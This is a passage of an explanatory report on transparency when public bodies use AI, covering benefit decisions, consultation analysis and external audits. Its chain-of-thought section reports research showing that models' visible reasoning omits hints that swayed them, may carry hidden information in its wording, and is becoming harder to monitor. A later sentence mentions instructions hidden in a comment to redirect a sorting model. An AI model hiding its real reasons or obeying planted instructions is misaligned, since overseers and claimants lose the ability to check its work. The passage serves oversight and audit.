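The exchanges were harmless, but the department had treated a chatbot conversation like an email. The UK's Freedom of Information Act covers information "recorded in any form", and US federal records law also applies regardless of format. Neither law helps if the conversation no longer exists. The US National Archives lets agencies destroy intermediary records, such as working files used to create a later document, once they no longer need them, unless the records provide evidence of decision-making. Under that rule, an official could delete a request to tidy his grammar but would have to keep the conversation about the 200 metres.

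Officials should not have to make this judgement for each chat. An office could keep every conversation that includes a case file for at least as long as an appeal is possible. It also has to check the supplier's settings. If the supplier deletes conversations after 30 days, the log may be gone before anyone reads an appeal filed on the last day allowed.

In Europe, the claimant can use data protection law to obtain the personal data an organisation holds about her, with some exceptions. A conversation about her file consists largely of such data. Freedom of information is the wrong route for her, since nobody else should be able to obtain her medical details by asking for them.

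Courts disclose less than ministers do. Under guidance first issued in December 2023, judges in England and Wales are personally responsible for anything produced in their name, but they generally need not describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover courts. A party to a case may therefore never see what the judge asked a chatbot about it, even though a journalist could obtain a minister's question to a chatbot about podcasts.

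### Visible reasoning

Many language models write intermediate reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In the mobility case, this text might include a comparison of the doctor's letter with the legal test and a mention of the official's inclination, and end with a refusal. It is useful to a reviewer as an explanation only if it is faithful, meaning that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer.

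Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which it can fail to be:

- The model may settle on an answer as soon as it has processed the question, and then generate a plausible justification.
- It may need to write the text to get the answer right, because writing gives it more steps of calculation, although the words do not describe those steps.
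- The text may carry information in its choice or order of words that no human reader would notice.

Some reasoning is also hard to read. When OpenAI reported a case of misbehaving agents, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the original text. Davies and Bearman propose that developers rate legibility from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). They would keep this rating separate from any measure of faithfulness, because a fluent account can be false.

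A public body may not receive the text of a model's reasoning at all. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviews what suppliers documented in May 2026, reports that OpenAI returned only summaries of the reasoning and that Anthropic's strongest models omitted the reasoning by default. Suppliers have some good reasons for this. Davies and Bearman mention that competitors could train their own models on the raw text, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information missing from the answer. But an office that stores only a summary cannot tell what was left out, and the full text may itself have misrepresented how the model reached its answer.

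### Planting a hint

Researchers most often test faithfulness with hints. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer but its visible reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning has left out something that changed the answer.

The disability office could run this test on 200 closed files by adding a note that a previous officer favoured refusal. Suppose the recommendation changes from grant to refusal in 40 files, and the reasoning mentions the note in 24 of them. The acknowledgement rate is 24 ÷ 40 = 60%. Some of the 40 might have changed by chance, so the office should also run the unaltered files twice. If six recommendations change from grant to refusal between those two runs, the note probably accounts for about 34 of the 40.

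An office that compares suppliers by this rate alone can choose badly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Files tested | 200 | 200 |
| Recommendations that changed with the note | 40 | 4 |
| Changes where the reasoning mentions the note | 24 (60%) | 1 (25%) |
| Changes where it does not | 16 (8% of files) | 3 (1.5% of files) |

Model B does worse on faithfulness but has far fewer hidden influences, because the note rarely affects it. The share of files with a hidden influence is the share that changed multiplied by the share of those changes where the model didn't mention the note. This gives 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08 for Model A and 0.02 × 0.75 = 0.015 for Model B.

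### Taking a stated reason away

The office can also test a reason that the model gave by removing the evidence for it. If the model recommends refusal because of the doctor's letter, staff can delete the letter from a copy of the file and run the model again. If the recommendation changes to a grant, the letter affected the result. If it stays the same, the letter was not necessary, but it may still have contributed, because the file might contain another sufficient ground. Staff therefore have to remove the grounds one at a time and then together.

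Researchers with fuller access can edit the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes, and paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake in the middle of the argument, it probably did not depend on that step. Paraphrasing tests for hidden information, because a model that does worse when the wording changes but the meaning does not must have been relying on the exact words. Lanham and colleagues found that how much the reasoning influenced the answer varied substantially between tasks, so a supplier's results on mathematics problems are weak evidence of how a model handles benefit files. An office that receives only summaries cannot edit the reasoning, but it can always remove a document from the file.

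### From the 2025 results to those of 2026

In the best-known hint tests of 2025, as Young recounts, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning is not necessarily more complete.

Many researchers still thought the models' written reasoning worth reading. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, described monitoring it as a promising but imperfect way to oversee AI, and one that might be fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argued that reading the reasoning could be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than watching only what a model does. This is compatible with the poor results, because a monitor that looks for sabotage across thousands of tasks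 can be useful even if the reasoning often leaves things out, whereas a claimant needs the reasoning to be complete in her own case.

Young's March 2026 study tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. Depending on the model, they mentioned the hints that had swayed them in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did, so an office has to test the model it uses.

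The reasoning least often mentioned the hints that most resemble what appears in an official's conversation with a model. It mentioned only 35.5% of consistency hints, which suggest that the model has already given a particular answer, and 53.9% of sycophancy hints, which suggest that someone favours an answer. Almost every long chat about a case contains earlier answers from the model and remarks about what the official thinks. Young also cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If other models behave similarly, a reviewer who reads their reasoning would notice harmful influences on an answer but miss more ordinary ones.

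The reasoning was still far more informative than the answer. A keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers, though short answers will also leave out much of the reasoning. Either way, an official who reads only the answer will miss most of these influences.

Small differences between models deserve little weight. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A supplier that reports 70% may be no better than one that reports 60% if the two define a mention differently.

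Dhoot reports in *Where does hint following and concealment arise* that eleven models readily followed simple hints, but had to write out their reasoning when using the hint required real computation. Visible reasoning should therefore be a better guide to how a model worked out a long benefit calculation than to how it reached a quick judgement that a claimant is not credible.

That advantage shrinks as models learn to do harder tasks without writing anything down. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two indirect measures of how easily a model's reasoning can be monitored: how well the model performs without visible reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Models performed better without visible reasoning when their initial training had made them better at predicting text,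 and also after some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, could increase control over the reasoning, as could training on model-generated text. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. A forum post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence linking text prediction to unwritten reasoning.

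Developers have reported that their own newer models are harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, developers file such evaluations with the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening in the models it tests before release.

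Developers can counter the decline with further training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This helped with three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors after other training, and also with models that had not been degraded in this way. But reasoning can be informative without being faithful. If the reasoning consistently argues for refusal before a refusal, a reader can predict the outcome, even if the real cause was a remark by the official.

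A public buyer can at least ask for test results. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading developers reports a full set of faithfulness tests, although each of the five broader indicators that Davies and Bearman recommend has appeared in at least one developer's reports. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released datasets and code that outsiders can use to run their own tests. A benefits office would probably learn more from testing a model on 200 of its own closed files than from either the developers' results or these public datasets.

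### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model calculates its answer using a very large set of numbers, and researchers with access to those numbers can study them directly. They often use a probe, a small program trained to recognise a piece of information from the model's internal values. Young cites research that used probes to look for information about an answer's correctness that was missing from the visible reasoning. Researchers can also change the internal values and see whether the answer changes.

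Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model uses a claimant's birthplace, even though birthplace never appears in its reasoning. She trains a probe to identify claimants born abroad from the model's internal values, and it is right for 95% of 1,000 files. This shows that the model contains the information, but the model may not use it. She then changes those values to resemble the values for someone born in the country, and runs the files again. If 12 recommendations change from refusal to grant and almost none change the other way, she has good evidence that birthplace affects some recommendations.

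The auditor could not have learned this from the model's own words, and it could lead the office to withdraw the tool. But it would not give the reasons for a particular refusal. A probe finds only what someone has trained it to find, so the auditor could miss an equally improper influence that she never thought of. Changing the model's internal values may also disturb other information stored in them. And if the supplier runs the model on its own computers, the office usually cannot examine those values.

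Even a perfect analysis of a model's internal values would be unsuited to an appeal. A claimant can dispute the statement that she can walk 200 metres by producing a physiotherapist's report, but she has no comparable way to dispute a statement that certain internal values raised the probability of the word "refuse". A finding that her birthplace influenced her case would support a claim of discrimination, but it would not show how the office applied the mobility test. The analysis also covers only the model, and the official might have refused for a different reason.

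Caputo hopes such methods may one day let courts check the substance of an agency's reasoning. He calls this speculative and separates it from the procedures he thinks agencies could adopt with current systems.

### What a citation can establish

Nobody can yet obtain a reliable account of how a model reached its answer, so an office can instead check whether the answer is correct and where the evidence for it is. If each statement in a summary cites a page, the official can compare the statement with that page.

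Suppose a summary makes 50 factual claims and gives citations for 40 of them. A colleague checks all 40 and finds that the cited page supports the claim in 34 cases.

citations that hold = 34 ÷ 40 = 85%

claims that are backed = 34 ÷ 50 = 68%

The supplier will probably advertise the 85%, but an official who relies on the summary needs the 68%. Ten of the 16 unsupported claims have no citation, and the other six have one that doesn't support them. Some of the 16 may still be true, but the official would have to search the file to find out. A supplier could raise the 85% to 100% by removing the six faulty citations, but the 68% would stay the same.

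Neither figure measures how important the claims are. If the 34 supported claims concern dates and addresses, and one of the other 16 is that she can walk 200 metres, the summary is useless for the decision. The colleague should start with the claims that the outcome depends on. Checking all 40 citations at a minute each takes 40 minutes, which may use up much of the time the summary saved.

Citations also cannot show what a summary has left out. In the mobility case, every citation could be correct even if the summary omitted the physiotherapist's report. To find omissions, someone has to read a sample of files without the summaries and list the relevant facts. If they list 20 facts for a file and its summary contains 15 of them, the summary covers 75% of the relevant facts.

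### AI-Voyager and its readers

*AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that shows how much careful design can improve citations. The system helps members of the public read and question the rules that govern AI, so it works with published documents rather than case files. Its library holds 3,653 versions of bills, laws, policies and strategies, totalling 278,021 pages. The software divides them into passages and records the version, page and exact position of each. It keeps conditions and headings with the clauses they qualify, because a clause can mislead without them, just as "can walk 200 metres" misleads without "on a good day".

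When someone asks a question, a language model searches for passages, judges whether they are sufficient, and can search again, up to a total of four rounds. It then writes an answer in separate statements, each with its evidence, and checks every statement against the cited passages. If support is missing, the system searches again or drops the statement. The same model does the searching, writing and checking, so it might misread a passage the same way twice. Gaikwad and colleagues state that these checks do not establish that an answer is legally correct.

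They tested the system on 360 questions, and for a third of these it had to find the relevant bills itself. Its top 15 passages included an average of 83.0% of the passages needed for each question, compared with 80.5% for the best baseline, which combined keyword search with search by meaning. This average is called macro recall. If a system finds both of the passages needed for one question and ten of the twenty needed for another, its macro recall is (100% + 50%) ÷ 2 = 75%, although it found only 12 of the 22 passages.

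The 83.0% therefore measures whether the system found the evidence, not whether it answered correctly. The gain of 2.5 points over the baseline is modest, and it took more than four times as many calls to a language model. Checking the statements and repeating the searches both helped, since recall fell to 76.5% without the checks and to 73.7% without the repeated searches.

Recall was 99.1% on another test, which used a fixed set of contracts and privacy policies. This is mildly encouraging for case files, where the office already knows which documents to search, though medical notes may be harder than contracts. At 83% recall, the average answer misses about a sixth of the needed evidence.

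Gaikwad and colleagues also watched 24 people aged 18 to 24, six of them in pilot sessions, use the system to understand two AI bills. After a demonstration that included opening a citation, each participant had nine minutes with the model for each bill. Participants could open the source from any answer with one click, but they rarely did so to check a claim. One praised the citations as a way to cross-check, then said, "I have not checked the sources here." Several trusted the answers more because they had citations.

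The participants were young, had little time and bore no responsibility for a real decision. An official who has to sign a refusal may be more careful, or may be less careful because he has forty other files. It is unwise to assume that officials check citations just because they can. Gaikwad and colleagues suggest showing the source passage next to each claim and asking readers to confirm a key provision before drafting. The disability office could require the official to open the passages behind the two or three decisive claims before signing, and log that he opened them. The log would show the cases in which he could not have read the passages, though it would not prove that he read them in the others.

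### Whether a justification can replace a faithful account

Mathematicians accept a proof if every step is valid, however its author came to think of it. Courts treat official decisions somewhat similarly, asking whether the stated grounds are lawful and the evidence supports them. Officials, like language models, cannot fully report their own reasons. On this view, an office need not know how a language model reached a recommendation if the office can give a justification that others can check.

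This is convincing when the law fixes the outcome once the facts are known. If a benefit has an income limit of €1,800 a month and the claimant earns €2,100, the refusal is correct whatever happened inside the model. Young describes a research method suited to such cases, Faithful CoT, in which the model translates a question into a program that produces the answer. The program's steps are then the actual reasons for the answer, though the translation can still be wrong.

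The argument is much weaker when the official has a choice. The mobility file could support either a refusal that cites the doctor's letter or a grant that cites the physiotherapist's report, and both drafts might have perfect citations. The justification then shows that the office was allowed to refuse, but not why it did. The office can measure how often this happens by having the model draft both outcomes for 100 closed files. If reviewers find both drafts adequately supported for 30 files, the justifications cannot explain those 30 outcomes.

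Discrimination could go unnoticed in cases like these. Suppose 100 claimants born abroad and 100 born in the country have equally mixed evidence, and the office refuses 70 of the first group and 40 of the second. Even if every refusal cites the right pages, comparing the groups reveals that something other than the evidence is affecting the decisions. A faithful account of the reasoning would reveal it too, but neither the model nor the official can be relied on to give one. To find out whether the model is a cause, the office can change the birthplace in copies of the files and run the model again, which requires no access to its reasoning or internal values. It would have to give the officials altered files as well to find out whether they are a cause.

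A checkable justification can therefore replace a faithful account of the model's reasoning when the rules allow only one decision. If the decision involves discretion, the office also needs tests across many cases and a full record of the conversation. Some people would prefer to keep language models out of discretionary decisions until their stated reasoning is faithful, which is reasonable where a mistake could separate a child from its parents.

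In the mobility case, the claimant's adviser can see from the log that the physiotherapist's report was in the file but missing from the model's summary, and that the official asked only for grounds to refuse. That is enough for the adviser to ask for a new decision from someone who has read the report, without knowing why the model left it out.

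## Tracing public comments through an AI-assisted consultation

Someone who is refused a benefit can ask the office why, but someone who comments on a draft policy rarely gets a personal reply, because the government answers thousands of people in a single report. The consultation is transparent to commenters if they can find out what happened to their comments, even if the government disagreed with what they said.

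The British government runs around 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. Analysts usually read a sample, write a list of themes, then sort every response under one or more of them. *Consult Evaluation* (2025), from a government AI product team called the Incubator for AI, describes Consult, a tool that uses language models for most of this work. Consult proposes themes for each question, officials edit the list, and the models then match every response to the themes. A dashboard shows officials how often each theme came up and lets them read the responses matched to it.

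### Comment 3112

Suppose a city plans to stop accepting coins on its buses, so passengers would have to pay by card or phone. It receives 5,000 comments. In comment 3112, a woman who looks after her mother writes, "Mum has dementia. She can't use a phone and she loses bank cards, so I give her coins for the bus." Fifty people make this point about a relative.

| Step | What happens to the comment | Link to store | Choice that needs a named person |
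|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | The city accepts it as genuine | Receipt number and original text | Which responses to exclude, under what rule |
| Draft themes | The model proposes 42 themes, including "Relatives who cannot carry a card" | Each draft theme to the comments behind it | How many themes to keep |
| Final themes | An official merges that theme into "Difficulty using the app" | Old theme to new theme, with the reason | Merging, deleting and renaming |
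| Sorting | The model puts 900 comments under the merged theme, 3112 among them | Comment to theme, model version, any correction | Which comments to check by hand |
| Summary | "Some respondents felt that older people would need help with the app" | Sentence to themes and comments | The wording, including "some" |
| Recommendation | Offer training in libraries | Recommendation to the sentences it relies on | Which concerns to act on |
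| Final policy | Coins end in September and training starts in August | Policy to recommendation, with reasons for rejecting others | Approval |

The policy addresses a different concern from the one the commenter raised, since training won't help her mother keep hold of a card. The model had listed her point as a separate theme, but it disappeared when an official merged the themes, perhaps to keep the report short. Nobody could have recovered it from the summary alone.

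With the links stored, she could enter her receipt number on the city's website and follow her comment through the table. A councillor could trace the training scheme back to the 900 comments and discover that it does nothing to address 50 of them. The receipt number also keeps her name private, although the city would still need to remove health details before publishing the comments. Caputo expects AI to help courts and the public query large records like this themselves. They could do this much more reliably if the agency had kept the links.

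Officials find the choices in the last column hard. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that some users of the British ministry's own tool struggled to decide between one general theme on accessible travel and a separate theme for each type of transport. Users had to justify each final theme in a comment, and the tool recorded why the models had created and combined the draft themes. The city could copy this and add the official's name.

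In its guidance, the ministry prefers phrases like "a dominant view" to exact percentages, because people choose whether to respond and any sorting contains errors. This is sensible, but it gives whoever picks the phrase a lot of influence. The city could limit that influence by publishing a scale in which "some", for example, always means 5% to 20% of responses.

### Consult against human reviewers

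The first test of Consult on a live consultation concerned the regulation of cosmetic procedures in Scotland. French, Ryall and colleagues (2026), in *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, give it an F1 score of 0.76 and report that it ranked the themes almost exactly as expert reviewers did. This score, also used in the CalFresh test, combines the share of the right themes that the tool found with the share of its own themes that were right:

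F1 = 2 × found × right ÷ (found + right)

If a reviewer puts a comment under two themes and Consult puts it under only one of them, Consult has found half the themes and added no wrong ones. Its F1 score for that comment is 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67.

A much larger test used the Department for Work and Pensions' consultation on health and disability benefits. For each of 17 questions, two people reviewed the same 1,000 responses, and single reviewers then checked up to 5,000 more. In all, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. The single reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses (average F1 of 0.816), while pairs of reviewers chose identical themes for 65% (F1 of 0.710). The Incubator concludes that reviewers agreed with Consult more than with each other.

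The design of the test favours that result. Reviewers saw Consult's themes already ticked and changed only what they disagreed with. Consult and a reviewer therefore differ only where that reviewer made a change, but two reviewers can differ wherever either of them did. If each of two reviewers independently leaves 73% of responses unchanged, both will leave only about 53% unchanged (0.73 × 0.73), and they will match on the rest only when they happen to make the same changes. Even a mediocre tool could therefore agree with reviewers more often than they agree with each other. Reviewers also spent a median of only 19 seconds on each response.

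The transport ministry ran a fairer comparison, in which people and its tool sorted the same responses separately. Agreement was 0.56 between the tool and people, and 0.52 among people, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nearly all of these responses came from paid online participants, who may write differently from people with a stake in a policy. Still, this is decent evidence that a model can sort comments into a given list of themes about as consistently as people can.

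Finding the themes is harder. On its own, the ministry's tool found 124 (75%) of the 165 themes that people had found. In live consultations, where officials edited the tool's list, the figure was 90%. Better models and different questions may explain some of the gap, but officials probably also accepted themes because they were already on the screen.

These tools save money. The government page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that initial testing suggested Consult would be 400 times cheaper than existing methods of analysis. The transport ministry estimates a smaller saving of 50–70% for a whole medium-sized consultation, since people still have to design the survey, review the themes and write the report.

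### A view held by one person in a hundred

The woman with comment 3112 cannot tell from either figure in the benefits test whether Consult would have kept her point. The Incubator also compared how Consult and the reviewers ranked the themes, and found that themes moved by half a place on average. But it left out themes that covered fewer than 5% of responses, and hers covers 1%. Reviewers marked 4.5% of responses as making a point outside the list of themes. The Incubator fairly takes this as reassurance that the list missed nothing common, but it still amounts to about 3,200 of the 70,738 responses in the single review. When reviewers corrected Consult, they added a theme almost three times as often as they removed one, so it missed themes more often than it assigned wrong ones. Responses from disabled people fell outside the list about as often as those from people without a disability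 (4.41% and 4.39%).

The city might hope to catch lost views by reading 100 comments at random. Each draw has a 99% chance of missing the 50 comments about relatives, so the chance that all 100 miss them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%. (It is very slightly lower if nobody reads the same comment twice.) The transport ministry gives its staff a calculator for this problem. In its example, a consultation with 5,000 responses and 15 themes needs a sample of 120, but this assumes that every theme appears in at least 5% of responses. A sample of 120 would miss a 1% view about 30% of the time.

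The city would need to read about 300 comments to have a 95% chance of seeing the view at least once. The ministry's reviewers took an average of 160 minutes per 100 comments, so reading 300 would take a full working day for one question. Even then, the view would have about a 20% chance of turning up only once or not at all, and a reader who sees it once may take it for an oddity.

Choosing carefully which comments to read helps more than reading a larger number. Suppose the city's form asks whether the respondent cares for a relative, 250 people tick yes, and 40 of the 50 comments expressing the view come from them. If the city read a random 30 of those 250 comments, it would have a less than 1% chance of missing the view (0.84³⁰ ≈ 0.005). The city should also read every comment that fits no theme. Finally, it should read a few comments from each draft theme that an official merged or deleted,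 a check that would have found comment 3112.

The transport ministry's tool also looks for "golden insights", themes that may matter to policy although only a few people mention them. Officials review these separately. This is a good idea, though someone still has to judge which of them matter. The ministry hoped to use the models' confidence to direct reviewers to likely mistakes, but that confidence was close to certainty for every classification it tested, including the wrong ones.

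### Tools that look for agreement

Some tools help people work towards a position they can share. Polis, an open-source platform used in Taiwan to discuss the regulation of Uber, asks participants to write short statements and to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. Nobody can reply to a statement. The software groups people who vote alike, then looks for statements that every group supports. Christopher Small and colleagues described its measure of this in 2021. For each group, the software calculates

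(agree votes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2)

and then multiplies the results together. Suppose bus passengers form one group of 800 and another of 200. "Keep coins on all buses" gets 720 agree votes from the first group and 40 from the second, which is 76% overall, but its score is only about 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. "Keep coins for people who travel with a carer's pass" gets 70% in both groups and scores 0.49. It ranks higher despite having less support overall.

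Polis leaves each statement in its author's words, so officials can't blur it by merging it with others. Organisers can also export the votes without names, which lets outsiders recalculate the groups and check whether the result depends on the number of groups. But the score also rewards bland statements, so "Buses should be safe" would score higher than both of the proposals about coins.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system built by researchers at Google DeepMind that writes new statements for a group. Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner by comparing the drafts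 in pairs. The members criticise the winning draft, and the system uses their criticisms to write and rank a new set of drafts.

The experiments had 5,734 participants. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. The mediators were ordinary participants, so a professional might have done better. Group members' views often moved closer together afterwards, and an analysis of the texts found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority. The researchers replicated the findings in a virtual citizens' assembly selected to represent the British population.

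A public body that used such a system would need to keep every opinion, draft and criticism, along with the predicted rankings. The rankings deserve the most suspicion because they decide which draft wins even though no participant made them. Organisers could ask some groups to rank the drafts themselves, then publish how often the actual winner differs from the predicted one.

### What a smooth summary hides

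A well-written summary can make 5,000 people sound as if they broadly agree even when they don't. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Beth Simone Noveck argues that every summary determines what an institution learns and what gets left out. She wants AI-assisted listening to preserve disagreement, trace summaries back to what people said, and let those people contest the result. Human analysts also flatten opinions, so AI summaries should be compared with their reports, not with a perfect record. But AI makes the flattening harder to notice because officials no longer have to read most of the comments.

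The city could print the strongest objection beside each conclusion and link both to the original comments, though this would make the report longer and few people might read it. The city could also ask contributors whether the summary is fair. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a tool that transcribes small-group conversations and identifies themes while the participants are still in the room to correct them. Doing this with 5,000 online respondents takes more staff time. If a tenth of them object to the draft and each objection takes five minutes to check, an official needs about 42 hours. An organised group could also flood this stage with objections.

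Outsiders could do some of the checking if they had the comments. According to *The tobacco industry at the health–environment nexus*, researchers could download 111 submissions to two Scottish consultations on disposable vapes, but the responses to a 2023 British government consultation on smoking and vaping were not public. For those, the researchers relied on a journalist's information request for the responses of 13 organisations. *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)* explains that the request was kept small so that it wouldn't be refused because of cost.

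### Ninety thousand objections to a vape ban

That consultation also showed how mass-produced responses can distort a count. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that the health department classified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that 81.3% appeared to oppose restrictions on disposable vapes when every response was counted, but 79.6% supported them when the flagged responses were excluded.

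These bots were easy to spot because they only ticked boxes, nearly all answered the same three questions, and many identical responses arrived rapidly from a few internet addresses. The department removed them and the ban went ahead. But the researchers, Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, could not check the classification, because the department withheld the technical data under exemptions for national security and law enforcement. They also could not establish who had sent the responses. A language model could now write 90,000 different comments, each with its own anecdote, and a tool like Consult would sort them into themes along with the genuine ones. Someone could also hide instructions to the model that sorts the comments inside a comment, and the transport ministry is testing its tool against this.

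CAPTCHAs and limits on submissions from one internet address make it harder to flood a consultation with fake comments. They also shut out some real people, such as care home residents who share a connection. Identity checks would block more fake comments, but people who fear their employer or landlord might then not comment.

Organised campaigns by real people need different treatment. In an earlier British consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came through campaigns. Deleting them would exclude people who chose to sign a standard letter, but mixing them with the rest would make the other 2,444 hard to find. An office can report the two groups separately and treat a repeated argument as one argument with many signatures.

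This works because a consultation is mainly useful for finding reasons and problems that officials had missed. The carers' point about coins is equally valid whether 50 or 5,000 comments make it. If the city wants to know how many residents oppose the change, it should survey 1,000 randomly chosen residents, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. Nobody can change the result of such a survey by sending in 90,000 forms, although it costs money and some people will not answer.

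## Letting outsiders inspect the system

An applicant who doubts a risk score usually cannot check it herself, much as the researchers could not check the health department's count of fake responses. She needs a court, an auditor or a journalist to examine how the score was produced. How much they can establish depends on the access they get.

### Five levels of access

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the welfare office's model is fair to shift workers.

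| Access | What she gets | What she can find out | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published summary | The register entry | That the office scores applications, for what purpose, and who answers for it | Whether the entry is true |
| Test queries | Scores for applications she invents | Whether irregular work raises a score when everything else stays the same | How often real shift workers get a wrong score |
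| Records of decisions | Scores, decisions and later corrections for real applicants | Error rates for shift workers and for everyone else | What causes any difference |
| Code and model | The program, its inputs and its settings | Everything the score depends on | What caseworkers do with the score |
| Internal documents and staff | Minutes, test reports, contracts, interviews | Why the office chose to look for overpayments, and which tests it ran | Anything that nobody wrote down or will admit |

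Outsiders who are given the code do not automatically get to see the decisions. With the code alone, the auditor could show that shift workers get higher scores, but not whether those scores are justified. Test queries are easy to offer, but they disclose more than an office might expect. Someone could work out every weight in the six-line points table from seven well-chosen queries.

Greece is unusual in requiring its public bodies to publish their administrative decisions on a website, called Diavgeia. The site holds more than 71 million decisions, according to *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (Antoniou, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025). The records include people's names, which may be acceptable for a building contract but not for a benefit refusal. A welfare office would have to remove names or let only selected people read the records.

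### Who can demand access

A court can order a public body to produce evidence, but only after someone has sued, and a person who doesn't know that a system scored her has no reason to sue. Audit offices can investigate without a complaint. A report by Rotterdam's audit office on the city's algorithms found that attention to ethical principles was not yet widespread there, according to a government answer to the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2021). Data protection authorities in the EU can demand the information they need from any organisation that processes personal data.

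British regulators have weaker powers over AI. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 have some responsibility for it, but none deals only with AI. They cannot test a system before its release or stop the release, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

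Researchers mostly depend on an agency's goodwill for access. Journalists can also use freedom of information laws, but the process is slow. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, made more than 100 requests in a dozen countries for material on welfare algorithms. Private suppliers are even harder to question. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes an inquiry into Danish welfare algorithms in which the supplier NNIT refused to discuss its contracts, citing confidentiality.

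### A fraud system that judges could not check

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") to pick out people to investigate for benefit, tax or labour fraud. Public bodies asked the social affairs minister to link their files, and the law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts and benefits. A risk model gave points for each suspicious fact and more points for rarer ones. If a person's total passed a cutoff, analysts at an inspectorate reviewed the case and could issue a risk report. The report stayed on file for up to two years, and nobody had to tell the person.

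Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two individuals challenged the Dutch State's SyRI system in court. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the State claimed that SyRI only compared existing facts using a simple decision tree. The judges could not tell whether this was true, because the State had disclosed neither the model nor its indicators. The State had argued against disclosure on the grounds that citizens who knew the indicators could adjust their conduct.

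The judges accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that the government could link files to fight it. But they found the legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to justify the intrusion into private life. The State said that the inspectorate had validated the model, but gave the judges no way to see how. The analysts' review did not satisfy the judges either, because how the analysts made the final selection was also secret.

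No independent body checked a SyRI project before it began. The members of the group that advised the minister represented agencies with an interest in catching fraud. The judges ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect.

The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that it would link people to fraud because of low status or a migration background. They did not find that it had discriminated against anyone, but because the model was secret, they could not assess whether the State had controlled that risk, and they counted this against the State. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence even though the COMPAS weights were secret.

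The judges objected to the lack of insight into the fraud model, "or at least" of further safeguards to make up for it. Their judgment therefore does not oblige governments to publish every such model. An independent reviewer with confidential access before each project might have been enough, though the judges did not say so.

### What journalists found in Rotterdam

Rotterdam had a similar aim, but it trained its model on past investigations. From 2017 to 2021 the model ranked the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk, and officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. Some recipients only had to send in documents, while investigators visited others at home, reportedly counting toothbrushes.

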